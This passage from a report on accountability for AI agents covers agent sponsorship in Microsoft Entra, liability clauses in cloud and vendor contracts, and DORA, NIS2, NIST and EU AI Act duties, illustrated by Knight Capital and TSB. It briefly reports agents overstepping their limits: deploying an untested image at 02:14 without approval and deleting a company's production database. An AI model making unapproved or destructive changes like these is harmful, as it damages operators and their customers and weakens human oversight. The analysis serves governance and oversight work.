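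If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra automatically transfers the role to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft. Administrators can also set up automatic emails that tell the manager and any other sponsors about the transfer. This addresses one gap in the running example, where the engineer who approved a class of changes had since left.

When a sponsor leaves and the role passes automatically to their manager, the record still contains a name, but the manager may know nothing about the agent. If three people on a team leave in one year and each sponsored ten agents, their manager inherits 30. People can also become sponsors without giving it much thought, because someone who creates an agent without naming a sponsor generally gets the role by default. A sensible company would ask each new sponsor to accept the role explicitly, and would require approval for every change the agent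 makes until the sponsor accepts.

An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a group has the sponsor's powers. This helps when the company needs someone to disable an agent during a holiday, but when a customer wants an explanation, each member can assume that another will provide it. Google's advice to give a postmortem one owner and several collaborators would work for these explanations too.

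Microsoft requires an agent to have a sponsor but not an owner. An agent can therefore have someone who answers for its existence, while only general administrators can change its settings. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the sponsor's powers. In one passage, only owners can re-enable a disabled agent, but in another, sponsors can enable and disable it. A company should test this before relying on a sponsor to restart an important agent.

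### What a person needs in order to answer for an agent

It is hard for a sponsor to answer for an agent if they can't see what it does or change what it may do. At a minimum, they must be able to read the agent's access grants and traces, or have someone explain them. They need the power to refuse new access, narrow existing access and stop the agent without asking anyone senior. They also need enough time to do this, which limits how many agents one person can reasonably sponsor. If their employer overrules them, for example by insisting on wider access to save money, the record should contain the name of whoever did so, and that person should answer for the result.

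Even a sponsor with all these powers shouldn't answer for everything. In the running example, several people had some control over the change at 02:14.

| Person | What they controlled | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | The task she gave the agent | Whether the task was clear and within its permitted work |
| The engineer who edited chat.yaml | The image in the file | Putting an untested image where an agent would deploy it |
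| The maintainer of the agent's tool | What the tool applied and logged | Applying the whole file but logging only the number of copies |
| The head of the platform team | The agent's access and the checks on it | Having no check on the image |
| The sponsor | Whether the agent keeps running | Explaining the incident and seeing that every repair has an owner |

Dana is the person most likely to end up in a moral crumple zone, because the log contains her name. She had no reason to expect a new image and was asleep when the agent deployed it. The sponsor has the widest duty to explain but didn't cause the fault. Separating the duty to explain from blame lets the company give customers one contact without pretending that this person caused the fault. The company should compensate the customers, since none of its employees agreed to insure them.

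### Responsibility between companies

If the company in the running example bought its agent, an agent vendor supplies the harness and tools, a model developer supplies the language model, and a cloud provider runs the cluster. The company that uses the agent is the operator. When an agent does damage, the contracts between these companies largely determine who pays.

Cloud contracts generally make customers responsible for their own configurations. The AWS customer agreement requires customers to configure services properly, secure their accounts and back up their data. It also treats certain actions that customers permit others to take as the customers' own. The full clause in an older AWS agreement covers any "person or entity" that the customer permits, assists or facilitates. An AI agent is not clearly either, but the vendor operating it is an entity. AWS would also probably treat a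 request made with the customer's credentials as the customer's own.

When AWS fails, its service terms let a customer request a credit for what it paid while the service was unavailable. If a company pays $3 an hour for a service that is down for 13 hours, it can request $39, however much business it lost. A company whose agent deleted the company's database can't claim this credit, because the service was available and carried out the request.

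Hosting companies have begun to mention agents directly in their legal terms. Vercel's *Updates to legal terms*, as copied to a web forum, covers Vercel's own AI features and outside agents that a customer connects to its account. The customer's settings determine what the AI features may do, and the customer is responsible for reviewing and authorising their actions. This requirement fits poorly with an agent that works at night, since customers buy it largely to avoid reviewing every step.

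Agent vendors can go further. Cortex, a small vendor, makes the customer solely responsible for how its agents are set up and for everything they do in connected channels. It doesn't develop the underlying models and gives no warranty for their output. These terms leave the customer with little to claim if the agent misbehaves, though one vendor's terms don't establish what is normal.

Model developers also limit what they might owe. OpenAI's *Service Terms* make anyone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT solely responsible for its configuration and for the actions they enable. OpenAI says its business agreement makes a customer liable for affiliated companies that use the service under it. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms, lists a clause that caps OpenAI's total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, to the extent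 the law permits. Under that clause, a company that paid $20,000 in that period and lost $500,000 through a faulty model could recover at most 4 percent of its loss.

A company that bought the agent from a vendor may have no contract with the model developer. xAI, for example, lets vendors include its model in their own products, but its terms create no contract between xAI and the vendor's users, and the vendor is responsible to xAI for those users. A company harmed by such an agent would normally have to claim against the vendor, which might then try to recover money from xAI under a separate agreement.

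Each of these terms moves the loss towards the operator. That is arguably a reasonable starting point, because the operator chooses the agent's permissions, knows how valuable its own data is, and can keep a separate backup more cheaply than a provider can insure every customer against every mistake. If vendors had to cover all losses, they would charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones.

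The case is weaker for faults the operator can't see or control.

| Party | What it is best placed to control |
|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's task, permissions and backups |
| Agent vendor | The harness, the tools, and whether the agent asks before deleting something |
| Model developer | The model's behaviour, and notice of changes to it |
| Cloud provider | How narrow a credential can be, and whether deletions take effect immediately |

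PocketOS's founder complained about these last two matters after his database disappeared, although he had created the token himself. When the operator is held responsible for the faults in every row, a whole company can end up in something like Elish's "moral crumple zone". Elish wrote about individuals, but the mismatch between control and responsibility is similar.

The usual terms also cover payment in much more detail than the vendor's duty to explain what happened. An operator can receive a service credit without learning why an agent deleted its environment, and it may need that explanation for its own customers. A large company can try to negotiate for it. For example, its contract could require the vendor to give 30 days' notice before changing the agent's model, keep traces for a year, hand them over within two days of an incident, and pay for changes that the agent makes outside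 its configured limits. A small company will probably have to accept standard terms, but it can still check before buying whether the vendor will supply traces, and it can keep a backup in an account that the agent can't reach. Statutory duties that a contract can't remove may also override some of these terms.

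## What do law and regulators require?

A contract can settle which company pays for an agent's mistake, but it can't release a bank or a cloud provider from its duties to a regulator. Most of these duties cover any change to an important computer system, whoever or whatever makes it. Regulators have enforced similar rules after expensive failures at two financial firms, Knight Capital and TSB. People and ordinary automation, not AI agents, caused both failures.

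### Knight Capital

In 2012, Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August, its automated order router bought and sold shares that nobody wanted for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the sequence in an order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

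1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers in stages. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to orders, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed the eighth server, and no second technician checked.
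4. On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
5. After the market opened, the eighth server responded to the flag by running Power Peg, which no longer knew when to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.
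6. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders with the flag kept arriving, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

The rollback restored the old code, which had been safe only because nobody was sending the flag, but now the flag was still being sent. The SEC doesn't say how much of the loss came from this step.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to limit the risks of trading directly on exchanges. The SEC found that Knight had been breaking the rule since at least July 2011, more than a year before the loss. One account had a $2 million limit, for example, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded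 it. Knight also had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system.

The breach was therefore the lack of controls, which the technician's mistake exposed. Under a similar rule, a company could be at fault if its agent can shrink a service without an enforced minimum, even before the agent makes a bad request.

### TSB

In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform. The data arrived intact but the platform failed immediately, according to Financial Reporter's *PRA fines former TSB CIO under SMCR rules over IT failures*. The failure affected 5.2 million customers, some of whom waited more than six months for normal service to return. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. The FCA then fined the bank £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority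 (PRA), which supervises banks, fined it £18.9 million, for a total of £48.65 million, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023).

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early, according to its *Final Notice* (2023). Norton Rose Fulbright explains that he had broken a rule requiring senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business meets regulatory standards. Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, the supplier that worked on the migration. Eight weeks before the migration, TSB still hadn't ensured that SABIS's way of managing its own suppliers was fully developed and met TSB's policy, according to the notice quoted by The Stack.

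The PRA fined the executive responsible for supervising the supplier, which is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone. If a British bank buys an agent and names an engineer as the agent's sponsor, that probably wouldn't protect the executive in charge of outsourcing. That executive would need evidence of having taken reasonable steps, such as the vendor's test results and the bank's own checks of them.

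### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to the DevOps Research and Assessment surveys) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 9, firms must ensure that "all changes" to their computer systems "are recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified". Firms can base their procedures on risk, so a small change may need less testing than a large one, but the Act does not exempt changes that software makes.

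*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the detailed requirements. The table applies them to the 02:14 request, assuming the company in the running example is a bank.

| Article | What the firm must do | What the bank would need for the 02:14 change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Have procedures for restart, rollback and recovery | Steps for restoring both the twelve copies and image 41 |
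| 12 | Log access, capacity and change events, protect the logs from tampering, detect logging failures and synchronise clocks | Audit entry 7f3a, stored where the agent can't alter it |
| 17 | Separate approval from requesting and implementing, test the change, document its purpose, scope, timing and expected outcome, and plan a fall-back | A record that covers the new image as well as the capacity cut |
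| 20 | Identify people and systems uniquely | A separate account for scaling-agent-7 |
| 21 | Grant the least access needed, limit shared accounts, and review access at least yearly, or every six months for critical systems | Grant G-101, which lapses after three months |
| 22 | Keep evidence of incidents securely | The trace, the logs and the state found at 09:05 |

The request would have broken Article 17, because nobody had tested image 42 or approved its release. An emergency change can follow a faster procedure if the bank documents and reassesses it afterwards, but saving idle capacity overnight is not an emergency. Running the agent under Dana's own login would also be hard to reconcile with Article 21, which requires users to be identifiable for their actions at all times.

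None of these articles sets a number of months for keeping logs. Each firm chooses a period based on why it records the events and how much risk they involve. A firm may keep evidence of incidents only as long as necessary. The EU corrected the wording of that provision in May 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow, so firms should check that they have the current version.

The Act also requires firms to record every incident involving their computer systems and to identify its root cause. If the incident is major, the firm must report it to its national financial regulator. The criteria for a major incident include the number of clients affected, the duration, any loss of data and the cost. For the largest banks, the national regulator immediately passes the report to the European Central Bank. The firm must also tell its senior managers, its board and any clients whose financial interests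 the major incident affects.

The deadlines come from a separate European Commission regulation of October 2024. A firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. If Dana's colleague discovered the fault at 09:05 and the bank classified it as major at noon, the first notification would be due by 16:00. The bank could meet that deadline without knowing why the agent acted, because the root cause belongs in the final report.

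### NIS2 and cloud providers

NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity directive. An implementing regulation from October 2024, also on EUR-Lex, applies it to providers of cloud computing, data centres and managed IT services, among others. Its annex requires them to document changes, and to test and assess them beforehand in line with the risk. If an emergency prevents this, the provider must record the result of the change and why it couldn't follow the procedure. Other parts of the annex cover much of what an agent's access-grant record should contain:

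- a register of access rights, with limits on the scope and duration of outside parties' access
- logs, where appropriate, of wider permissions, administrators' actions, changes to critical configuration or backup files, and any pause in logging
- unique identities, with each user's identity linked to a single person
- regular tests of whether the provider can restore its backups.

Two of the regulation's rules are hard to apply to agents. The first requires separate identities for systems and their users, and an agent could count as either. If it counts as a user, somebody has to link it to one person, and a group of sponsors might not be enough. The second allows a supplier to connect only after requesting authorisation, and only for a set time, such as the length of a maintenance job. A vendor's agent that monitors a cluster continuously would need repeated authorisations or a broad interpretation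 of "set time".

NIS2 requires cloud providers to report significant incidents to their national authority or cybersecurity response team. A provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if, for example, a cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if availability is limited for over an hour for more than 5 percent of its EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. An incident is also significant if it causes a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

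These thresholds cover outages better than bad answers. The regulation describes "limited availability" mainly as a service that is much slower than usual or lacks some of its functions. The chat service had neither problem after the 02:14 change, so a provider could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report the incident unless its losses were large enough. Model-serving faults can fall outside mandatory reporting for much the same reason that error monitoring misses them.

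### NIST controls in the United States

US federal agencies must follow *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue that NIST publishes as SP 800-53. The government's FedRAMP programme also applies it to cloud providers that sell to those agencies. Other companies adopt it voluntarily or because a customer's contract requires it.

Control CM-3, on configuration changes, requires an organisation to decide which types of change it controls, review each proposed change for its effect on security and privacy, and document the decision. The organisation also chooses how long to keep the records. CM-5 requires it to restrict who can make changes.

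Control AU-10, on non-repudiation, is more demanding. It calls for "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed actions that the organisation selects. A shared key can't provide this evidence, and neither can a log that the agent can edit. The words in brackets describe an agent working for Dana quite well, although NIST wrote them before such agents were common. They are less helpful for an agent that runs on a schedule and acts for no individual. NIST includes AU-10 only in its baseline for high-impact systems, so many systems that follow the catalogue don't have to meet it.

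### When an agent falls under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Addleshaw Goddard, these include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety, or property, according to the definition copied in SpringLex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*.

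The Act's introductory recitals are narrower than the reference to property, which, taken alone, could cover any agent able to destroy a customer's database. The recitals describe components that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. One example is a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count.

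The agent that resizes the chat service is therefore almost certainly not high-risk, even if it runs in a very important data centre. An agent that shuts down overheating machines to prevent a fire probably is high-risk. Cooling is harder to classify, because a data centre needs it to function but its failure could also damage the building. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that they cover digital infrastructure.

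For a high-risk agent, the Act divides the work between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build the agent so that it records events automatically | Monitor the agent in use |
| Keeping logs | At least six months, for logs it controls | At least six months, for logs it controls |
| Technical documentation | Ten years after the agent reaches the market | None |
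| Human oversight | Design the agent so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it |
| Serious incidents | Report to the national market surveillance authority, within two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption | Immediately inform the provider first, then the authority |

The six months are a minimum, and other laws may require longer. Six months would have been long enough to cover the Medicare breach, but might not be for an access grant that takes longer to cause harm.

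No agent has to meet these high-risk duties yet. They were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July to postpone them. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says legislators chose a fixed date, so companies shouldn't expect another delay just because technical standards are late.

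High-risk systems already in use by then generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This rule is hard to apply to agents, whose vendors may replace the underlying model several times a year. If a new model counts as a significant change, few agents would keep the exemption for long. If it doesn't, an agent installed in November 2027 could be making quite different decisions two years later and still be exempt.

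### The 02:14 change at a bank and at a small firm

The running example could take place at an EU bank or at an EU software company with 30 employees and €4 million in annual revenue. The software company is too small for NIS2, which mostly covers organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in both revenue and assets.

| | Bank | Small software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Change record, testing and independent approval | The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires them | No general EU duty, but customers' contracts may require them |
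| Audit log | The bank must keep one and set a retention period | The firm decides |
| Incident record | Every incident that involves its computer systems | Personal data breaches |
| Report of a major outage | To the national financial regulator | To customers, if their contracts require it |
| Report of a personal data breach | To the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours | The same |
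| High-risk duties under the AI Act | None for this agent | None for this agent |

The law places these duties on the bank, which has to assign them to people. The platform team could keep the change record and the fall-back plan, a security team the logs, and an incident manager the timeline and the reports. If the chat service only tells customers when branches open, seven hours of worse answers would hardly be a major incident, and the bank would record the cause and fix it without notifying the regulator. If customers use the service to dispute payments, and it lost track of their disputes during long conversations, the bank would have to count the affected customers and transactions before deciding whether the incident was major.

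The small firm could lawfully have no change record, although it would then struggle to explain the fault to its customers. But if the agent had accidentally deleted a database of customers' names and messages, that would be a breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, even if nobody stole the data. The firm would have to document the breach, and would also have to notify the data protection authority unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone at risk. A working backup could make that risk much smaller.

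The firm would also take on more duties if it sold the chat service to the bank. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers, such as a duty to help during an incident. Cloud providers covered by NIS2 must likewise ask their suppliers, where appropriate, for prompt notice of incidents and the right to audit them. A small agent vendor's contracts might therefore require it to keep logs that meet a bank's standards, even if no regulator contacts it.

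### Could a second agent approve the change?

Article 17 of the delegated regulation requires the "functions" that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. It doesn't say that the approver must be human. A bank could argue that a second agent satisfies the rule if a separate risk team owns the agent and the agent cannot make changes itself. The Knight case lends this some support, because the SEC wrote that a double-check of the deployment could have prevented the failure, and a program that compared the code on all eight servers could have done that check as reliably as a technician.

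But comparing servers is a narrow task with a known right answer, while approving a change requires judging whether it is a good idea. The regulation requires independent approval to ensure objectivity and prevent conflicts of interest. If the platform team sets up both agents, one function controls both the request and the approval, even if the log shows separate accounts. The Act also requires appropriate managers to approve the change-management process, so people can't withdraw from change management entirely.

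None of these rules mentions an AI agent as an approver, and the question didn't arise at Knight or TSB. Until a regulator answers it, the safest option for a bank is to have people in an independent team approve changes, individually or by class. A second agent can still review the plan, but the bank shouldn't count that review as the independent approval.

### Is the deployer or the vendor at fault?

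Under Article 28 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial firm that buys technology services remains "fully responsible" for its own legal duties. If a vendor's agent makes an untested change, a bank can't avoid responsibility to its regulator by blaming the vendor, much as TSB couldn't pass its fines on to SABIS by pointing to the supplier's failings. The bank may still be able to recover its losses from the vendor, depending on their contract and national law.

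Under the AI Act, a company that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose, such as shutting down overheating machines, takes on the provider's duties for that use, even if it didn't build the agent. The original vendor must usually supply the company with information, unless it has clearly ruled out turning the agent into a high-risk system. The vendor's terms of use could therefore determine how much help the company gets.

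Neither law determines who compensates the people harmed. The European Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 but later withdrew it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which will cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. People will be able to claim compensation from a manufacturer if its defective software injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Businesses can't use the directive to recover their own losses, and it doesn't cover data that people use for their work. If an agent destroyed a European car rental firm's bookings, as happened to PocketOS's customers in April, the firm would have to rely on its contract or on national law.
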